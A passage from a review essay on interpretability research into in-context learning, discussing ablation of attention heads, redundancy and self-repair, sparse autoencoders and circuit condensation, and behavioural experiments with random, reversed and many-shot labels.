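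In Pythia 1B, Xu removed two groups of late heads separately and together. Removing the heads that attend to the right name raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing those that attend to the wrong name lowered it by 33. Removing both groups lowered accuracy by 53 points and changed the margin from 4.00 to −0.47. This joint loss is about twice the 26-point loss obtained by adding the separate effects.

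Xu interprets these late heads as part of a second, redundant route. However, removing a group of earlier heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 82 points, so the late heads cannot replace them and may instead depend on them. Xu's set-up also calls for caution because GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues reported 99.3% on similar sentences.

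A margin can also fail to show damage, because it compares only two answers. On about 41% of prompts, the intact OLMoE ranked some other word above both names, and a margin between the names would not reveal an increase in such errors. It's best to report both measures.

In studies of few-shot learning, Gao and Gao measured margins, while Bansal and colleagues, Crosbie and Shutova, and Yin and Steinhardt relied mainly on accuracy. Measuring margins in the last three experiments would take little extra work and make them more informative.

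### Copies of one operation or parts of a code

Low-rank reconstruction is a way to investigate whether many heads repeat one operation or each supply a different part of the answer. Even a clean series of margins doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Suppose twenty heads respond differently to pleasant and unpleasant sentences. For each head j, one can subtract its average output on unpleasant sentences from its average output on pleasant ones to obtain a vector δ_j. Stacking the twenty vectors as rows gives a matrix D. If all the heads write the same distinction in the same way, every row is a multiple of one vector v:

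δ_j ≈ c_j v

The matrix then has a rank of about one. If the heads write different parts of a code, a good approximation needs several directions. One can test the approximation by replacing each head's δ_j with its reconstruction from the first few directions and checking whether the margin is preserved.

A low rank does not show that the heads are redundant. Ten heads that each add 0.2 in the same direction give a matrix of rank one, but the model may still need most of them to reach the right answer. Heads can also write in the same direction on different prompts, for instance if one responds to complaints about food and another to complaints about travel. Averaging over prompts would hide this difference.

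A useful companion test is to remove all but one head and amplify its output to the strength of the whole group. If the heads are copies, this should restore the answer. When Gao and Gao amplified three readers to replace seventeen others, the answer was only partly restored. Low-rank reconstruction of the same readers would help show whether any are copies.

Another way to break up a computation is to use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Gemma 1 2B on few-shot prompts for tasks such as giving opposites and translating words.

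The paper reports two kinds of feature. Task-detection features respond to completed examples earlier in the prompt. Task-execution features respond just before an answer, with about 90% of their total activity on the arrow that separates a question from its answer. Adding some of the execution features to prompts without examples made the model better at the corresponding task. Disabling the detection features also disabled the execution features, which is good evidence that the detection features activate the execution features.

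A single feature can combine the outputs of many weak heads. This makes the circuit easier to describe but doesn't show whether all of those heads are necessary. Kharlapenko and colleagues also selected features using a gradient-based estimate, which can miss components that have a good substitute.

Attribution graphs, a related method, trace how features lead to an answer on a particular prompt. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), they hold attention fixed at the pattern from the original run. This seriously limits their use for in-context learning, because choosing which examples to attend to can be a central part of the computation. A graph might show that a head copied "bar" from an earlier example, but not why the head attended to that example. Nobody seems to have published an attribution graph of a few-shot prompt.

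### Training a behaviour into fewer connections

Researchers can also change the model to make its circuit easier to study. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) repeatedly cuts the connections least important to a behaviour and trains a small addition to the weights to restore the original outputs. The method keeps a cut only if accuracy stays within 5 percentage points of the full model's and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%.

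Across four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, the method produced smaller circuits than the best search of an unchanged model in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of about eight on average. Without the training, the same procedure gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 cases, so most of the reduction came from changing the model. Circuits for continuing a repeated sequence shrank by a factor of about 18. The tests did not include learning from worked examples.

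Condensed circuits can be small enough for tests that would otherwise be infeasible. In 19 runs, the circuit had at most 13 connections, and Senthil Kumar tested every subset. In eleven of these circuits, no smaller subset worked. Tests of all pairs in 48 runs found interactions in every circuit, so even in very small circuits the parts did not all act independently.

It's less clear how well a condensed circuit explains the original model. Condensed circuits gave the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5% of test examples, and their connections tended to be ones that already ranked highly in the original. But training to match a model's answers does not guarantee that the computation stays the same.

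In the name task, Senthil Kumar swapped the information that certain heads use to reject the wrong name, according to Wang and colleagues. The swap should reverse the model's choice, and it did so in 93% of cases for the condensed circuit but only 64.5% for the original model. The condensed circuit therefore follows the published explanation more closely than does the original model, which it is meant to explain. The condensed circuit also omitted three of the eight backup heads.

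Condensation may thus remove the redundancy that researchers want to understand. Researchers can use a condensed circuit to form a hypothesis about one way the original model performs a task, but they still need to test it in the original. They cannot use the condensed circuit to determine how the original would respond to losing a head.

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) trained a specially designed language model from scratch, with a penalty for units being active together. One concept that had involved 562 units could then be edited through a single unit, with no reported loss of quality. This suggests that a model can perform well without representing a concept so redundantly, but it does not show which units in an ordinary model are redundant.

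### Which test detects which case

The table shows the results we would expect in the four situations that can make a single ablation appear harmless. All measurements are margins, and the patterns are idealised.

| Test | Unused | Redundant | Distributed | Self-repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a group and compare the loss with the sum of the single losses | No loss either way | Greater than the sum | About equal to the sum | Greater than the sum, if the group includes the repairing heads |
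| Remove more and more heads | The margin stays level | It stays level, then drops | It falls steadily | It falls less than the direct effects predict until the repair fails |
| Compare the remaining heads' outputs before and after a removal | No relevant change | No relevant change | No relevant change | Later heads change, and holding them at their original outputs increases the loss |
| Remove a circuit and search again | The main circuit is still there | A second circuit works about as well | Any remaining circuit is weaker | A second circuit depends on heads that changed after the removal |

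The table omits low-rank reconstruction and condensation because neither method can identify any of these cases by itself. A rank of one is compatible with both redundant and distributed heads, and condensation changes the model whose heads are being studied.

Real heads can also fit more than one description, and Gao and Gao's reader heads seem to. To check these heads for self-repair, one could repeat the joint removal while holding later heads at their original outputs. If holding the later heads fixed did not increase the loss, redundancy among the removed heads would be a better explanation than self-repair.

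The hardest claim to establish is that a head is unused, because it might matter in some combination that nobody has tested. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used an output close to zero as their criterion. For a given prompt, this is more direct evidence than any number of harmless removals.

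## What behavioural studies found without locating a mechanism

Researchers can learn a lot about in-context learning without ablating anything. They change the prompt and infer from the model's answers which parts of the prompt it used. This requires no access to the weights, so it works on commercial models that run only on their developers' servers. The whole model runs every time, so the results don't depend on whether one head could replace another.

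Behavioural researchers got results earlier and on larger models than circuit researchers did, and redundancy inside the models is probably only part of the reason. Behavioural studies also have to deal with redundancy in their prompts. A prompt can contain several clues to the same answer, and removing one may change little even if the model uses it.

### Random labels

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the labels of the worked examples with random ones and measured how much worse the models did. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. They accessed the largest model, GPT-3, through its public interface.

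Random labels lowered performance by at most 5 points, with average drops of 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Other changes often lowered it more. Replacing the examples' inputs with unrelated sentences reduced performance by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words reduced it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mostly by showing the model what the inputs look like, which labels are possible and how to format the answer.

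Later work showed that this conclusion was too strong. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo and colleagues (2022) point out that averaging over datasets hides large differences between them. They varied the share of correct labels on 17 datasets and fitted a straight line to the results. With their settings, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong. On a task with two labels, replacing correct labels with random ones makes half of them wrong, which would lower accuracy by about 15 points. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between entirely correct and entirely wrong labels. Most of the datasets where labels seemed not to matter were ones where the model could hardly do the task.

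Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the experiment with newer open models and recorded the probability of the right label as well as accuracy. On a sentiment test, random labels substantially reduced accuracy in only one of four Falcon models, the 40-billion-parameter version, but lowered the probability of the right label in all four. For the largest Llama 2 model, the log-likelihood of the right label fell on all nine tasks, by between 0.04 and 0.80. Measuring only accuracy can therefore miss the effect of random labels, as it can miss the effect of losing a weak head.

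Kossen and colleagues give other reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little damage. The damage grows with the number of examples and the size of the model. Min and colleagues mostly used 16 examples, and only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters.

The random-label experiment is in effect an ablation of the prompt. A model that can already recognise a favourable review can classify the query without learning anything from the examples' labels, as long as it has the set of allowed answers. Random labels remove the information about how reviews map to labels but leave this existing ability intact. A small drop in performance therefore doesn't show that the model makes no use of labels, just as a small drop after removing one head doesn't show that the head was inactive.

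Testing whether a model can learn from labels requires a task that it cannot solve from prior knowledge. Kossen and colleagues created one from private messages that two of them had exchanged, asking models to identify who wrote each message. All but one of the models they tested did better than guessing, so models can learn a new relation between inputs and labels from a prompt.

Even when examples raise accuracy, the model may be recalling training data instead of learning from the examples. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, found that adding examples usually brings out more memorised training data. When examples improved performance over a prompt with none, the improvement correlated very strongly with the amount of memorised text, though this doesn't establish that recall caused it. The examples' inputs without their labels were the most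 effective at bringing out memorised text, which could help explain why random labels did so little harm in the earlier experiments.

### Reversed labels

Unlike random labels, which give a model no rule to learn, reversed labels give it a consistent rule that contradicts what it learned in training. If the examples label every favourable review "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive", the model can follow either the examples or the labels' usual meanings, and its answer shows which had more influence.

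In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested whether models follow examples with reversed labels. They used five families of models, three of them from OpenAI and available only through its interface, and six two-label tasks with 16 examples per class. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that follows reversed examples should score below 50%. One large OpenAI model fell from 90.3% with correct examples to 22.5% with reversed ones. Reversing every answer would have lowered its score to 9.7%, so it mostly followed the examples. Small models barely changed their answers, and the original GPT-3 models fell to about chance but not below it.

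Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges as models get larger, and found that instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, weakens it. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31% when labels were reversed, whereas none of their instruction-tuned versions fell below chance. Tuning did improve learning from examples when the labels were invented, such as "foo" and "bar", and word meaning did not interfere.

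Kossen and colleagues dispute both parts of this account. In their experiments, smaller models also changed their predictions when shown reversed labels. Large models followed the reversed labels better than chance but remained much less certain than with ordinary labels, and adding more examples eventually stopped narrowing this gap. Wei and colleagues count a model as overriding its prior knowledge if most of its answers follow the examples, while Kossen and colleagues also require it to become as confident as it would be with ordinary labels.

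Whether small models can learn reversed labels from a prompt was still an open question in 2025. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* argues that small language models cannot flip their labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, some with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, could learn reversed labels on tasks about understanding a given text. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models that relied on the prompt alone struggled severely with reversed yes-or-no answers, but training on the same examples helped considerably. Success evidently depends on the task and the number of examples as well as on model size.

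### Hundreds or thousands of examples

Longer context windows let researchers put far more examples into a prompt, a method called many-shot prompting. Min and colleagues had found little benefit beyond eight examples, but *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) reported that performance kept improving past 2,000 and sometimes exceeded that of models fine-tuned on thousands of examples from the same dataset.

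Min and colleagues suggested that a model can learn the format and the possible labels from a few examples, and that more examples mainly help it learn which label goes with which input. If so, performance that keeps improving into the thousands of examples is a sign that the model is using the labels. But it could be using them in a simple way, such as copying the label of an example that closely resembles the query, since a longer prompt is more likely to contain such an example.

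Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, separate tasks where finding the most similar examples is enough from tasks that require understanding all the examples. The best of the 12 models they tested did well on the first kind with prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, while many models' performance on the second kind dropped at only 16,000. Adding examples improved performance on classification and summarisation, but performance on translation and reasoning showed no clear trend. Many-shot results on one kind of task therefore may not hold for another.

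More examples can also help a model to follow reversed labels. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reuses a financial news test from Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in which the examples reverse the usual sentiment labels. The model needed substantially more examples to adopt the reversed labels than to adopt a persona. The paper also adds a vector to the model's activations to push it towards or away from the reversed labels. A single formula for the combined effect of the examples and the vector predicted new results with a correlation of 0.96, but it does not identify which attention heads produce the effect.

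### Does redundancy explain the lead of behavioural work?

Redundancy would slow circuit research without slowing behavioural research. If either of two heads can supply an answer, a behavioural test correctly records that the model can do the task. But a researcher who looks for important heads by removing them one at a time will miss both, because the remaining head still supplies the answer.

Behavioural tests avoid the problem of redundancy as long as researchers ask only what a model can do. When they ask what information the model uses, redundancy between sources of information can mislead them, as it did with random labels. Researchers needed further experiments with different tasks and measures to correct that first impression.

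Redundancy makes a mechanism harder to find, but not impossible. Wang and colleagues described a circuit in GPT-2 small that kept most of the model's performance, even though the model has backup heads.

Even if redundancy slows circuit research, it may not be the main cause of the gap. The ideal test would compare two models that differ only in how redundant their heads are. The closest evidence comes from a tiny transformer that Musat and colleagues trained. It had one head per layer, and ablation cleanly identified its mechanism. But the model also had open weights, took almost no compute to run and performed only one task, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the absence of spare heads.

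### Other reasons for the gap

Apart from redundancy, the most obvious explanation for why these studies did not locate a mechanism is limited access to weights. Min and colleagues could test GPT-3, and Wei and colleagues could test OpenAI models whose sizes were not public, because they needed only the outputs. Nobody outside OpenAI could have removed an attention head from these models.

Behavioural tests also take less compute than removing heads. Testing 100 prompts takes 100 runs for each version of the prompt. Removing each head once on the same prompts takes 102,400 runs in a model with 1,024 heads, and testing pairs of heads would take more. Olsson and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues both ran into this limit with their large models. Behavioural researchers also limit their runs. Wei and colleagues used only 100 test questions per dataset, and Min and colleagues ran GPT-3 on six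 datasets instead of 26. But the number of runs they need does not multiply with the number of heads. Kossen and colleagues obtained results for every number of examples from a single run by reading the model's prediction at each label in the prompt.

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) list our poor understanding of in-context learning as one of 18 obstacles to making language models safe. They worry that without knowing how it works, developers cannot predict how a prompt might change a model's behaviour or get around its safeguards. They argue that current interpretability methods are not scalable or general enough to explain in-context learning as a whole, so researchers have to restrict the prompts and tasks and study one case at a time.

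They also blame the breadth of the subject. Most theories cover learning from worked examples, but models can also learn from feedback during a conversation, or learn several tasks in sequence. The artificial problems that make theory tractable may be too simple for the results to carry over to language. Even for linear regression, researchers disagree about which learning algorithm a transformer implements. In discussing in-context learning, they do not list redundancy as an obstacle.

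Disagreement over measures probably explains less of the gap, because it affects both kinds of research. Circuit researchers have used the same name for few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference, and behavioural researchers have disagreed because some recorded accuracy and others recorded probabilities.

Circuit research also has a harder goal than behavioural research. A behavioural researcher can report that larger models follow reversed labels more often, and the finding is complete without an explanation. A circuit researcher who wants to explain it has to establish it and then identify the components that produce it. Behavioural research would therefore keep some of its lead over circuit research even if every model were open and had no spare heads.

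Limited access and cost seem to explain better than redundancy why behavioural results came first and cover the largest models, since researchers face these obstacles before they remove any attention heads. Redundancy matters more for open models that are small enough to ablate thoroughly. In Llama 3 8B, for instance, researchers can run almost any experiment, but it is still hard to interpret the result when removing a head does not hurt performance.

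### What the outputs leave open

Different mechanisms can produce the same answers on the prompts tested. Suppose a prompt contains hotel reviews, with happy ones labelled "foo" and complaints labelled "bar". One model copies the label of the example most similar to the query, while another infers the rule that complaints are labelled "bar". Both would label most reviews correctly, but they could disagree on a complaint about a seaside hotel if the only example that mentioned the seaside was a happy one. A researcher who did not include such a query would conclude that the models work alike.

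Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, trained transformers and a simpler kind of network to do linear regression from examples in the input. Both learned in context when the test data resembled the training data, though the transformers came closer to the standard statistical solution. The transformers also did better when the test data differed slightly, while the simpler networks faltered. Both got worse when the difference was severe.

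*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* compares transformers, Mamba models and hybrids of the two. Mamba models have no attention heads and carry information forward in a running state instead of looking back at earlier positions. When the labels were reversed, all the models showed qualitatively the same learning curve, although those with attention gained most from additional examples. A curve of this shape therefore can't show that a model uses induction heads or any other kind of attention head.

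Some researchers have tried to narrow down the possible mechanisms by changing which parts of the prompt a model can attend to. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* reports that performance stayed nearly the same when each example could attend only to its neighbours, while the query could attend to everything. This suggests that most of the benefit of a long prompt comes from the query attending to the examples, rather than from the examples attending to one another. But the method already requires access to the model's internals, and it doesn't identify the heads involved. The finding probably won't hold for every task either, since Bakalova and colleagues' country-to-capital circuit needed links between examples.

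### A possible mechanism for reversed labels

Anwar and colleagues say interpretability research could help explain how model size affects the handling of false information. They also mention a 2023 study in which Halawi and colleagues gave models examples with wrong labels and found heads in late layers that attend to the false labels and copy them. Gao and Gao have since looked for the cause of the size effect.

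They compared four Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts with twelve examples. The labels were words with a relevant meaning, such as "animal" and "food", and each prompt also appeared with these two words exchanged. Gao and Gao then split the margin into two parts:

R = (M_normal + M_exchanged) / 2

P = (M_normal − M_exchanged) / 2

M_normal and M_exchanged are the margins in favour of the answer that the examples support. R is the part of the margin that comes from the examples, and P is the part that comes from what the words mean. With exchanged labels the two oppose each other, so M_exchanged = R − P. The last column of the table covers heads that suppress the influence of word meaning. To find them, Gao and Gao removed heads one at a time and added up the increases in P.

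| Model size | Margin, normal labels | Margin, exchanged labels | R | P | Sum of increases in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.73 (23 heads) |
| 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 2.06 (24 heads) |
| 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 3.61 (54 heads) |
| 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 4.03 (74 heads) |

When the labels are swapped, the smallest model favours neither answer, while the largest clearly favours the answer the examples support. Word meaning has more influence in the larger models, but the influence of the examples grows faster. Gao and Gao suggest this is because the readers become stronger and the brakes, the heads that write against a label, increasingly suppress the words' usual meaning.

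This explanation of a behavioural result is plausible, and behavioural tests could not have supplied it. But the only evidence for it is a correlation across four models, and several other quantities also rise at every size, including the summed effect of the readers. The researchers examined 288 heads in each of the two smaller models and 640 in each of the larger ones, so part of the increase in the last column could come from testing more heads. Summing the effects of removing heads one at a time is also risky, because the effects of Qwen's heads are not always additive.

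The result also doesn't reproduce all of the earlier behavioural findings. Wei and colleagues' smallest PaLM model had 8 billion parameters, the same as the largest model in this series, so whether a model follows reversed labels must depend on more than its size. They also found that instruction tuning made models less likely to follow reversed labels. But in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, instruction tuning raises R to 7.30 and P to 6.75, which slightly increases the exchanged-label margin from 0.35 to 0.55, although word meaning gains a little more influence relative to the examples.

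A more direct test would be to remove, all at once, the heads that suppress word meaning. If their effects were additive and R stayed the same, P in the largest model would rise from 2.85 to 6.88, and its exchanged-label margin would fall from 1.05 to about −3. The model would then answer by word meaning, as Wei and colleagues' small models did. If the margin fell much less, either these heads are not what lets the model follow exchanged labels, or other components compensate for their loss.
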